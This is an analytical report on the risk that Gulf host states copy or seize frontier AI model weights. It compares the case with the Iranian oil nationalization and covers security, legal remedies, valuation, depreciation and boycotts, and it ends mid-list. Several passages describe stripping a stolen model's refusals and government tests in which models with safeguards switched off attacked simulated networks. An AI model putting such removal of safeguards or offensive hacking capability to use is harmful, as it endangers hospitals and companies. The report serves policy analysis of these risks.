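The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements should come quickly if companies coordinate, according to the report, but securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years. If builders leave protections out of a campus already under construction, those protections may be hard to add later.

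A more hopeful assessment, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), concludes that a developer could now use proven technology to build an SL5 data center for running models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that the critical components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited outside connections, software that stays fixed, and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends such a site for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

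A commercial campus in Abu Dhabi is different, because it is supposed to serve many customers over fast connections and switch models often. Restrictions on entry also offer less protection in a country where the government decides which restrictions the police must respect. A small site built this way for one sensitive customer is easier to imagine, though the developer would still rely on hardware in another state's territory.

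Without a security standard, outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's assurance that its weights are safe in the Gulf. IAPS complained that no standard existed specifically for AI data centers. In July, the American standards agency NIST took a step toward filling that gap with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and missing protections and makes basic recommendations.

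### Has anyone stolen weights?

Leading models have leaked before. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online for anyone to download after Meta shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND cites both incidents and counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time irreversibly leaked. As far as anyone knows, no government was involved. But both models leaked through people the developers had given access, and hosting weights abroad increases the number of such people unless the developer keeps the keys.

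Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they mention other breaches at leading companies. In one, intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

The best-known incidents since then have not been weight thefts either. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview in April 2026 through an outside contractor's access. They could use the model, but no one reported that they had copied its weights. The incident was still a bad sign for weights hosted abroad, because a data center there needs many contractors.

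Just Security describes disclosures in February 2026 of industrial-scale copying by distillation, which means asking a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The result is an imitation of the original, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. Distillation works just as well on a model in Virginia as on one in the Gulf, so we learn little from it about the danger of hosting models abroad. But a state that wants a good model could use distillation instead of stealing one, and even a perfect secure weight module would not prevent that.

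The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a government that had them would have good reason to say nothing. RAND reports that many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. Hearing of no case should then lower the estimate only to about 47 percent.

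The lack of public reports is better evidence about criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom. Any of these would be hard to keep secret.

There is hardly any evidence on whether weights are safe from a host state. Closed models have run in the Gulf for only a short time, and the clean record through the end of 2025 comes largely from data centers in the United States, where the host government was not the suspected thief.

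## Can the loss be undone or paid for?

Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC) eventually settled for £25 million and a share in a new consortium. One argument against the oil analogy is that the loss of a model's weights can't be settled this way, because a copied file can't be uncopied and no sum of money would make up for it. The argument is mostly right about recovering the weights and right about the harm to everyone else, but it is too pessimistic about compensating the developer.

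### Handing back a copy

The leading case on what a state owes after an unlawful taking arose from Poland's 1922 takeover of a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia. Germany later sued, and in 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, held that a state that unlawfully takes a business must restore it or, if that is impossible, pay its value. Both sides agreed that Poland could not restore the factory, so compensation was the only remedy left.

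The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, also put restitution first in its articles on state responsibility. The state must re-establish the situation that existed before its wrongful act unless that is "materially impossible" or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over money. Political or administrative difficulty is not an excuse.

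The developer still has its original, so it gains nothing if the host returns a copy. To make the developer the only holder again, the host would have to delete every copy it made and recover any it passed on. This is possible in principle, so calling the loss of weights irreversible by nature is too strong. If there is only one extra copy and the host wipes it, the developer is back where it started, which AIOC's shareholders were not in 1954.

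A host would struggle to prove that it had destroyed every copy of the weights. An inspector can watch technicians shred a disk but can't confirm that it held the last copy, because another could sit undetected on a drive locked in a safe. A host that let inspectors in could more easily show that it had stopped running the model at scale, because serving it to many people takes thousands of chips in large buildings.

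Deletion also leaves behind whatever the host made with the copy. Its engineers may have trained a second model on the first one's answers, and it is unclear whether the host would have to delete that model too. The commission describes a 1933 case in which an arbitrator refused restitution of forests in the Rhodope mountains, partly because the forests had changed since the taking and partly because other people had acquired rights in them. Whether third parties can block restitution depends partly on whether they acted in good faith. A company that bought weights from the host, knowing where they came from, would have a poor case for keeping them, but the developer would have to find the company first. If someone has posted the weights online, restitution is impossible.

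Oil companies seldom got their property back either. In the Aminoil arbitration, over a concession that Kuwait had canceled, both sides agreed that restoring it would be impracticable. Three arbitrators ruled on Libya's oil nationalizations of the 1970s, and only one ordered Libya to reinstate the concessions. Texaco and Standard Oil of California won that order but accepted crude oil as a settlement. Payment could end an oil dispute because everyone could see who had the field. A developer that accepts money for its weights still won't know who else is running its model.

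### Can a state expropriate something the owner still has?

Investment treaties generally require a state to compensate a foreign investor for expropriation, whether direct or indirect. Seizing a campus is direct expropriation. Copying the weights transfers no title and leaves the developer free to use them, so the developer would have to claim indirect expropriation. Tribunals then usually ask whether the state substantially deprived the investor of the value, use or control of its investment. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note from a law firm that handles such disputes, gives the example of Bear Creek, a Canadian company that planned a silver mine in Peru. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that the project depended on, and a tribunal found indirect expropriation.

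Silent copying looks like a weak case on this test, since the developer's revenue may even be rising.

The result changes if the investment is the exclusivity rather than the file, and a well-known U.S. case supports that view. The chemical company Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data, much of it trade secrets, in order to sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use such data when it judged competitors' applications, though Monsanto kept its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the right to exclude others is central to them. Once others may use the data, the owner has lost that property, and the court called the data's remaining usefulness to Monsanto "irrelevant." On this reasoning, a developer can lose its property in the weights even if it still has the original file in Virginia.

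But Monsanto lost on much of its data, for reasons that should worry developers. The court saw a possible taking only for trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality. Before then, the government had made no such promise. Afterwards, the law stated what the agency could do with the data, so a company that submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell its products, could hardly claim a taking. Even for the protected years, Monsanto would have no claim if the statute's arbitration scheme compensated it for the data's lost market value.

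A developer that sends weights to a country whose law already lets officials inspect or copy them is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. It would want an express promise of confidentiality from the state itself rather than the operator. The court also noted that the property right in a secret extends only as far as the owner protects it, so a developer that is careless with its keys could lose its legal claim as well as its weights.

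A more recent case supports the opposite conclusion. Jim Olive, a Houston photographer, alleged that the University of Houston had downloaded his aerial picture of the city, removed his name and used the picture to promote its business school. He compared each unauthorized copy to the raisins in a 2015 U.S. Supreme Court case, in which the federal government had taken part of a farmer's crop and owed compensation for it. In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021), the Supreme Court of Texas rejected the comparison because the raisin case was about tangible things, and held that a state's violation of a copyright, "without more," is not a taking. The lower court had reasoned that Olive could still use, license and dispose of his picture. Copying model weights likewise leaves the owner able to use them, whereas seizing oil, like seizing raisins, deprives the owner of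 it.

Which case fits better probably depends on what the host does with the weights. After a work is copied, its owner can still enforce the copyright against everyone else, but publishing a secret destroys it. If the host runs the model for its own ministries without sharing the weights, they remain secret from everyone else, and the developer's position resembles Olive's. If the host gives the weights to a competitor, the developer's position is more like Monsanto's. Both rulings interpret American constitutional law, so an international tribunal could draw on them but would not have to follow them.

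The developer may not need to win this argument, because investment treaties typically also promise fair and equitable treatment and "full protection and security." A state that steals an investor's secrets has arguably broken both promises, however a tribunal classifies the theft. If a tribunal agreed, the host would owe compensation, but only for the loss the developer can prove. The host might answer that it acted for national security. Quinn Emanuel notes that many modern treaties have an exception for this, and that some let the state judge when it applies.

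### What is a copy worth?

Tribunals generally start from fair market value, the price a willing and well-informed buyer would pay a willing seller. The International Law Commission points out that this value is harder to determine for unique assets than for ones traded every day. Developers hardly ever sell closed weights, so there is no market price to use.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a developer spends $1 billion training a model and expects to earn $2 billion from it, before that cost, by the time a successor replaces it. On launch day the host copies the weights and gives them to a local company. That company wins over Gulf customers who would have brought the developer $100 million of the $2 billion. Leaving out interest and risk, the developer's loss could be any of these:

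| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of training | $1 billion |
| Market price of the whole model | up to $2 billion |
| Market price of a license for the host state only | about $100 million |
| Lost exclusivity, if the copy stays in the host state | $100 million |
| Lost exclusivity, if a competitor gets the copy and price competition cuts worldwide profits by 60 percent | $1.2 billion |

The cost of training is the easiest to prove, but the developer still has the model it paid to train. The price of the whole model is too high, because the developer is still selling it. The value of lost exclusivity comes closest to the real damage, but in this example it varies twelvefold depending on where the copy goes after the theft, which is what the developer is least likely to know.

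A tribunal would probably settle on a figure near the bottom of the range. The commission reports that tribunals prefer valuing assets to forecasting income and are reluctant to award speculative profits. When they have awarded future profits, the investor usually had a contract or a well-established history of dealings. Canceled contracts with Gulf customers would meet that standard, but a claim that a competitor is undercutting the developer with its own model would do so only if the developer could show who the competitor is and how it is doing this.

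Net book value, another common measure of compensation, would work even worse for model weights. Aramco's American owners were apparently paid an updated version of it, but they had wells and pipelines on their books. American accounting rules generally require a company to write off research and development spending immediately, so a model it trained itself may have a book value close to zero.

Compensation also depends on the date of valuation. In the Chorzów case, the court valued the factory as of the day of payment rather than the day of the taking, which helps an owner whose property has since gained value. A model loses value over time, so a developer would want the rule in many treaties, which uses the value immediately before the taking. With interest from that day, even a very late payment could cover the commercial loss.

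The rest of a data center is much easier to value. Chips have list prices, buildings have construction costs, and a large campus has billions of dollars' worth of each. The biggest claims after an open seizure would therefore be ordinary property claims from the owners of the chips and buildings, who may not include the developer. If the host returned the site after a few months, the owners could still claim lost income. The commission traces such claims to old disputes over ships, such as the *Montijo*, an American vessel seized in Panama, whose owners were awarded a sum for each day it was held.

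Another of its examples is a claim by the mining company Phelps Dodge against Iran, in which the tribunal found that the business was too young to have proved itself viable. In such cases tribunals generally award only what the separate assets would sell for. The owner of a campus that has been running for a few months might therefore get the price of its chips but nothing for its expected profits.

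### Which treaties cover the Gulf?

A claim needs a legal basis, and for American companies in the Gulf this is a bigger obstacle than valuation. The United States has had an investment treaty with Bahrain since 2001, and it probably protects Amazon's data centers there. A free trade agreement with Oman, in force since 2009, includes an investment chapter. As of 2025 the United States had no investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, so an American company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh has no treaty protection of its own.

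An American company may be able to gain treaty protection by holding its Gulf business through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the UAE, such as Britain. Quinn Emanuel warns that the company has to do this before a dispute is foreseeable, and that some treaties deny protection to subsidiaries without substantial business of their own. The subsidiary must also own what it is suing over, and the weights would normally belong to the American parent. A British subsidiary that leases a server hall could claim for the lease, but not for the weights stored there unless the parent had given it rights in them.

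A contract can fill part of the gap. Hajjaji (2025) explains in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* that investors often have disputes arbitrated in the financial free zones of Abu Dhabi or Dubai, which operate under English common law and have their own courts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards. Investors dealing with a state should also look for a waiver of sovereign immunity.

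The parties could agree in advance on the damages owed for a leaked copy, which would avoid most of the valuation problem. But Hajjaji cautions that local law may not fully recognize damages set this way. A contract with the operator also doesn't bind the host state's intelligence service unless the state has signed it.

If other remedies fail, the American government can bring a claim on the developer's behalf. This is known in international law as diplomatic protection, and whether to use it is a political decision that the developer doesn't control.

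### Years to an award

Investment disputes are slow. These are some of the cases Quinn Emanuel discusses. The firm chose them to make legal points, so they are not a representative sample. The starting years mostly come from the case numbers.

| Case | Begun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall v. Germany (closure of nuclear plants) | 2012 | Settled for €1.4 billion in 2021 |
| Windstream v. Canada (halt to offshore wind projects) | 2013 | C$25 million awarded in 2016 |
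| Infrastructure Services Luxembourg v. Spain (renewable energy payments) | 2013 | €101 million awarded in 2018; Spain's attempt to annul it failed in 2021 |
| Bear Creek v. Peru (silver mine) | 2014 | Expropriation found in 2017 |
| E.ON v. Spain (renewable energy payments) | 2015 | €300 million awarded in 2024; annulment proceedings pending |
| Huawei v. Sweden (exclusion from 5G networks) | 2022 | Still pending in mid-2026 |

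The finished cases took between three and nine years to reach an award or settlement, while developers replace their models within months. By the time a tribunal ruled, the host could have used the copy for the model's entire commercial life. That delay makes an order to stop using the model nearly worthless. It weakens a claim for money less, provided the tribunal values the weights as of the date of the taking and adds interest, and money is the usual remedy in these cases.

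States usually pay or settle when they lose an arbitration. In a study of awards through 2021 by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, about 90 percent of damages awards with known outcomes ended in voluntary payment or a settlement, according to Quinn Emanuel. But collecting from a state that refuses can be very hard. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman with an award against Russia, spent more than a decade looking for Russian property that courts would let him seize, and recovered only part of what Russia owed him. Creditors can generally seize only a state's commercial assets. The Gulf governments own many of these abroad, but often through separate companies, whose assets may be harder to seize.

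The 90 percent figure comes from cases in which the investor knew what the state had done. A developer has no case if it never detects the copying or can't prove who did it.

### Everyone else

Whoever holds a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Criminals could use it to find flaws in a hospital's software, or the host could pass it to a rival of the United States. The hospital and its patients would not be parties to the developer's claim, and the valuation above does not include their losses.

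International law sometimes makes a state pay for harm across a border. In the Trail Smelter case, sulfur dioxide from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in the United States, which received compensation based on the land's lost value. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris, Canada claimed cleanup costs. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the amount claimed.

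In both cases, the source of the damage was obvious and its cost could be measured. Canada claimed only costs that were reasonable, directly caused by the crash and possible to calculate. A copied model can cause harm through a longer chain of events, in which the host copies the weights, someone passes them on, and a criminal uses them against a hospital in a third country. The commission excludes damage that is too indirect or remote, and a tribunal could well put the hospital's losses in that category. The hospital's government would also have to show that the host had broken an obligation owed to that government, and copying an American company's file may not break one.

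If the weights reach a rival's military, the United States loses part of a technological lead that has no market price. Compensation covers only damage that can be assessed in money. For other injuries to a state, the legal remedy is "satisfaction", such as a formal apology.

Seized oil could also fuel a hostile army, but each barrel had to be delivered by tanker and could be burned only once. A copied model can serve any number of users at the same time.

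Paying the developer may even leave outsiders worse off. In the worked example, the host could pay $100 million and keep the weights, in effect buying a license that the developer never offered. This was a normal way for an oil nationalization to end, and outsiders were little affected by whether the state or the companies owned Aramco's shares. With weights, outsiders need the copy destroyed, and a developer paid in full has less reason to insist on that.

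## How long would seized weights stay valuable?

The oil that Iran left in the ground in 1951 was still worth pumping in 1954. Seized weights would probably lose most of their commercial value within a year because cheaper or free models would catch up, though the weights could still be used to cause harm for much longer.

### Falling prices

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, is falling about 13-fold a year, or halving about every 3.2 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 13). *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. It cites earlier work in which the rate was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

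The table shows what $1 million worth of AI work would cost later, at Epoch's rate and at the bottom of the 5-to-10 range.

| Time after the seizure | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $277,000 | $447,000 |
| 1 year | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 years | $5,900 | $40,000 |
| 3 years | $460 | $8,000 |

Three years is about as long as the quickest of the finished arbitrations took.

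These figures are only a proxy for the value of the weights. They track the price customers pay for a given result from any model, and the holder of an old model doesn't automatically share in the savings. Suppose the host charges $3 for work that costs it $1 in chips and electricity to do with the seized model. At Epoch's rate, competitors would sell equally good work for $1 after about five months. The host would then make no profit, even though the model works as well as ever.

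In practice, the profit would probably last somewhat longer. Part of the fall in prices comes from better chips and more efficient software, some of which would also make the old model cheaper to run. Benchmarks also don't measure much of what customers pay for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A cheap new model with the same score as the seized one might be worse at a particular job, so some customers would stay with the seized model.

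### Free competitors and newer models

A host in a dispute with the US government might be unable to buy newer American models, so it could have reason to keep using a seized one after others had switched to better ones. But it could still download open-weight models for free, and once one of those was as good as the seized model, having the seized one would give the host no advantage.

The best recent measurements of this lag cover only hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

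The lag starts when the closed model is released, which may be well before the host seizes it. With a lag of four to seven months, a host that seized a model three months after its release would stay ahead of the free alternatives for another one to four months.

Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. But DeepSeek's model did worse on the long simulated attacks, so it was not a full replacement.

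The lag could widen again. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will follow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a lag of a year or less on several general measures for models that fit on a home computer. Epoch infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

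Developers regularly replace their own models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later. GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI offered in the UAE, already has at least five successors: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

All this applies to a single seizure, after which the developer sends no more models. Depreciation gives the developer little protection against a host that secretly copies each new version as it arrives, because that host always has a recent one.

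### The chips in the same building

Saudi Arabia's oil fields can last for generations. Data center operators typically replace AI chips every three to six years, often while the chips still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity.

Most of the money also goes to the chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, and servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning one. A host that seized a campus would therefore have to spend heavily on new chips within a few years, although the land, buildings and power connection would last longer.

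Seized chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a campus with 1 percent of this capacity would have about 0.2 percent a year later if nobody added to it. But its chips would still do as much work as before, and they could run whatever model was best at the time. They hold their value far better than the weights, which is one more reason to think that a state openly seizing a campus would mainly want the hardware.

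### Revenue, advantage and harm

Falling prices mostly affect the revenue a holder can earn from weights. Two other kinds of value, an advantage over rivals and the ability to do harm, don't follow prices in the same way.

The advantage from seized weights can outlast the revenue from them, but it eventually ends, and how soon depends on the rival. A copied model might put a government ahead of a neighbor that has nothing comparable, until the neighbor buys or downloads something as good. If the host passed the weights to a Chinese developer that was six months behind, the American developer would lose that lead at once. It would regain some of it with its next release, probably within months, as long as the Chinese developer couldn't copy that one too.

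A model doesn't have to be ahead of others to do harm. If it can break into a hospital's network today, it can still do so after ten better models have come out, unless the hospital has improved its defenses. Better models matter indirectly, because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws.

### Hacking as a test case

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. They gave it initial access to The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a planted 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to finish. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and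 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing. The best models did this with an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it with none.

Although Kimi K3 was clearly behind, nothing developers have released since July has made it worse at hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot has published the weights. Anyone who runs them can expect to get through a network like The Last Ones about one time in ten, for as long as such networks exist. That estimate rests on ten attempts, and the simulation had no defenders watching, as a real company might.

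AISI's next big test shows how much the target's defenses matter. It used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A thief using GPT-5.6 Sol's weights would have trouble breaking into a company defended as well as Zero Energy, but one using either Astra model's weights would not.

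AISI switched off the models' safeguards. A thief could do the same, so the results are closer to what a thief could do with the models than to what an ordinary customer could do. But the test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

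How fast stolen weights become harmless therefore depends on how fast ordinary organizations secure their systems. Software makers are fixing flaws at a record rate. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it. Another NCSC official also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because companies can't yet rely on automated defenses.

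Later that month the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, partly because capable open models had become cheap. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explains that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This is encouraging for a well-run bank, but it suggests that an old model can stay dangerous to other organizations for years, since many don't fix weaknesses they already know how to fix.

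A stolen model adds to the harm criminals can do only until an equally capable open-weight model is available, though, because they can then use that one instead. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A theft takes that time away. If the lag of four to seven months also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027, and defenders would lose roughly three to six months to a theft in early December. If open models fail to catch up, or their developers decide not to publish the most dangerous ones, the theft would matter for longer.

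### Could a short possession have lasting effects?

The main objection to treating weights as a wasting asset is that the holder could use them to build better AI. If a seized model speeds up a country's own research for six months, the country keeps the results after the model is obsolete. The oil cases offer no close parallel, because oil doesn't help its holder develop a better fuel.

There is now some evidence that models speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers performance on well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).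 METR guesses that AI causes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. On one combined benchmark score, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version, it said it was plausible that it had passed that mark (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. On November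 10 Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D from increasing, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If that is right, a copy of the weights taken at the right moment could be worth more than any oil field, even if its market price fell quickly.

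Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remain quite uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how much research as a whole speeds up when coding gets faster. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher's output has more than doubled, assuming that the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of work, computing power for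 experiments, and data.

More importantly, METR measured Anthropic as a company, and the host would have only its model. Anthropic also has experienced researchers and its own data and tools, and it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. METR's figures don't show how much of a doubling another laboratory would get from the same weights.

Suppose a laboratory that normally makes one month of progress per month uses the seized model for six months and makes twelve months of progress. Even after it returns to its old pace, it stays six months ahead of where it would have been, and that gain could grow if its own improved models kept research moving faster. It has gained on other laboratories, but probably not on the developer, which has had the same model all along, and newer ones too, and so has probably made at least as much progress in those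 six months.

Gaining anything in this way also requires a serious laboratory. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a frontier developer, but China has several close enough to the frontier to use such a model well, so the objection is strongest if a copy made in the Gulf ends up in China.

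## Could the output of seized weights be boycotted?

A model's answers would be much harder to boycott than oil. A boycott could work only against exports, because a host state that uses a seized model only in its own ministries sells nothing that foreigners could refuse to buy. Cutting off the supply of a model is easier than boycotting its output. In June 2026, for example, a single letter from the American government led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide.

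### Why a boycott of oil was possible

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC) had built the Abadan refinery for export, so most of the refinery's output had to leave by sea, and Iran needed other companies to ship and sell it. Staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, reported in 1952 that seven international companies controlled most of the refining, transport and marketing facilities outside the United States. A paper from a later cartel investigation, published by the State Department, attributes all foreign refining to the seven, which can't be literally true because the Soviet Union refined its own oil.

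A cargo also spent days or weeks at sea, with papers showing where the ship had loaded, so the owner had time to find it and sue. In July 1952 Winston Churchill told Parliament that Britain regarded the oil as AIOC's property and would take "all practical steps" to stop Iran from selling it, according to Hansard (1952).

### The Rose Mary and the Miriella

The tanker *Rose Mary* entered the harbor of Aden, then a British colony, on the evening of June 17, 1952, carrying Iranian oil. An AIOC representative asked the master to hand over the cargo, and he refused. The company went to court and got a temporary order against removing the oil, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons two days later (Hansard (1952)).

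The Iranian government had sold the cargo to an Italian company. The charterers admitted that it came from AIOC's plant at Abadan (Ziegel, 1959, *Confiscation in English Private International Law*), but argued that the nationalization laws had given Iran the right to sell it. The court ruled for AIOC on January 9, 1953, in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co., Ltd. v. Jaffrate and Others (The Rose Mary)* (1953). The judge reasoned that international law is part of English law and forbids a state to take a foreigner's property without adequate, prompt and effective compensation. Iran had paid nothing, so a British court would not recognize the taking, and the oil still belonged to AIOC.

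Ziegel doubted this reasoning. He could find almost no reported case in which an English court had refused to recognize a foreign government's act because it broke international law, and American courts had repeatedly accepted such acts.

AIOC was less successful in Venice, where the tanker *Miriella* arrived with Iranian crude in February 1953. The company asked a court there to impound the oil until a court in Rome decided who owned it, but the Venice court saw no prima facie reason to do so. Eden pointed out that the Venice court had not ruled on ownership (Hansard (1953)), but its refusal left the buyer free to unload.

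AIOC tried again in Tokyo, against the Japanese company Idemitsu, which had fetched petrol and light oil from Abadan in its own tanker. According to the report of the High Court of Tokyo's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha* (1953), AIOC traced the cargo by its octane value, arguing that oil loaded in southern Iran with such a high value must have come from its concession and one of its refineries. The Japanese courts also rejected AIOC's claim.

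So a buyer could reduce the legal risk by choosing its port. But in all these cases everyone agreed that the oil came from Iran, and there was a cargo the court could impound.

### Three ways to use a seized model

If the host uses the model only in its ministries and security services, the questions and answers never leave the country. No foreign company carries the answers or takes payment for them, so a boycott is impossible.

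The host could also offer the model to its own population, free or for a fee. Local networks can carry the traffic, and local banks can process any payments. Apple and Google could remove the app from their stores, but people could still use the service in a browser. The home state could forbid its own companies to use the service in their branches in the host country, and the host might lose some good customers. But the home state has little influence over the host country's schools and shops.

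A service for residents probably wouldn't earn enough to pay for a large campus, though. If a million people paid $20 a month, the service would take in $240 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus costs. A host that wants to recover the cost of such a campus from the model would have to sell abroad.

A boycott could reduce foreign sales. Foreign customers usually pay through banks and card networks that depend on the American market, and Washington could order them not to deal with the host's AI company. Many businesses also buy AI through the large American cloud companies, which could refuse to offer the model. The United States could also put sanctions on the buyers, so that an Italian bank using the service would risk losing access to dollars.

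Few companies would take that risk for an ordinary chatbot when they could download an open-weight model of similar quality. Iran's customers also had alternatives in 1951, when they could buy oil from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The boycott would be weakest if the seized model could do something that no freely available model could, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Buyers of that capability would include governments and criminals who don't pay by credit card, so card companies couldn't block their payments.

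A boycott would also be harder to enforce than one on oil shipped by sea. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so a million answers take up about as much data as two hours of high-definition video. A reseller in a third country can put its own name on the service, and its customers may not know whose model they are using. The host could also sell the weights themselves in one transfer, after which there would be no flow of answers from the host to interrupt.

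A lawsuit like AIOC's in Aden wouldn't work either. AIOC sued for the *Rose Mary*'s cargo on the ground that it owned the oil. A developer owns the weights, but it probably doesn't own the text a customer in Milan gets from them. It would have to sue over the misuse of a trade secret instead, and first show that the service runs on its model.

### Can a developer prove that a model is its own?

A watermark won't help boycotters identify the output of seized weights. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method for marking the text of Claude, its AI model. When several words would do equally well, the software uses a secret key to choose among them, and anyone with the key can later test for the pattern. As the AI researcher Raschka notes, this happens while the model is running and requires no retraining. The watermark therefore isn't in the weights, and a host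 that runs its own copy can leave it out.

Researchers have had more success in recognizing models by their behavior. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, borrow an idea from scholars of old manuscripts, who work out which text a scribe copied by looking for shared variants. The method works like this:

1. The developer gives its own model thousands of multiple-choice questions.
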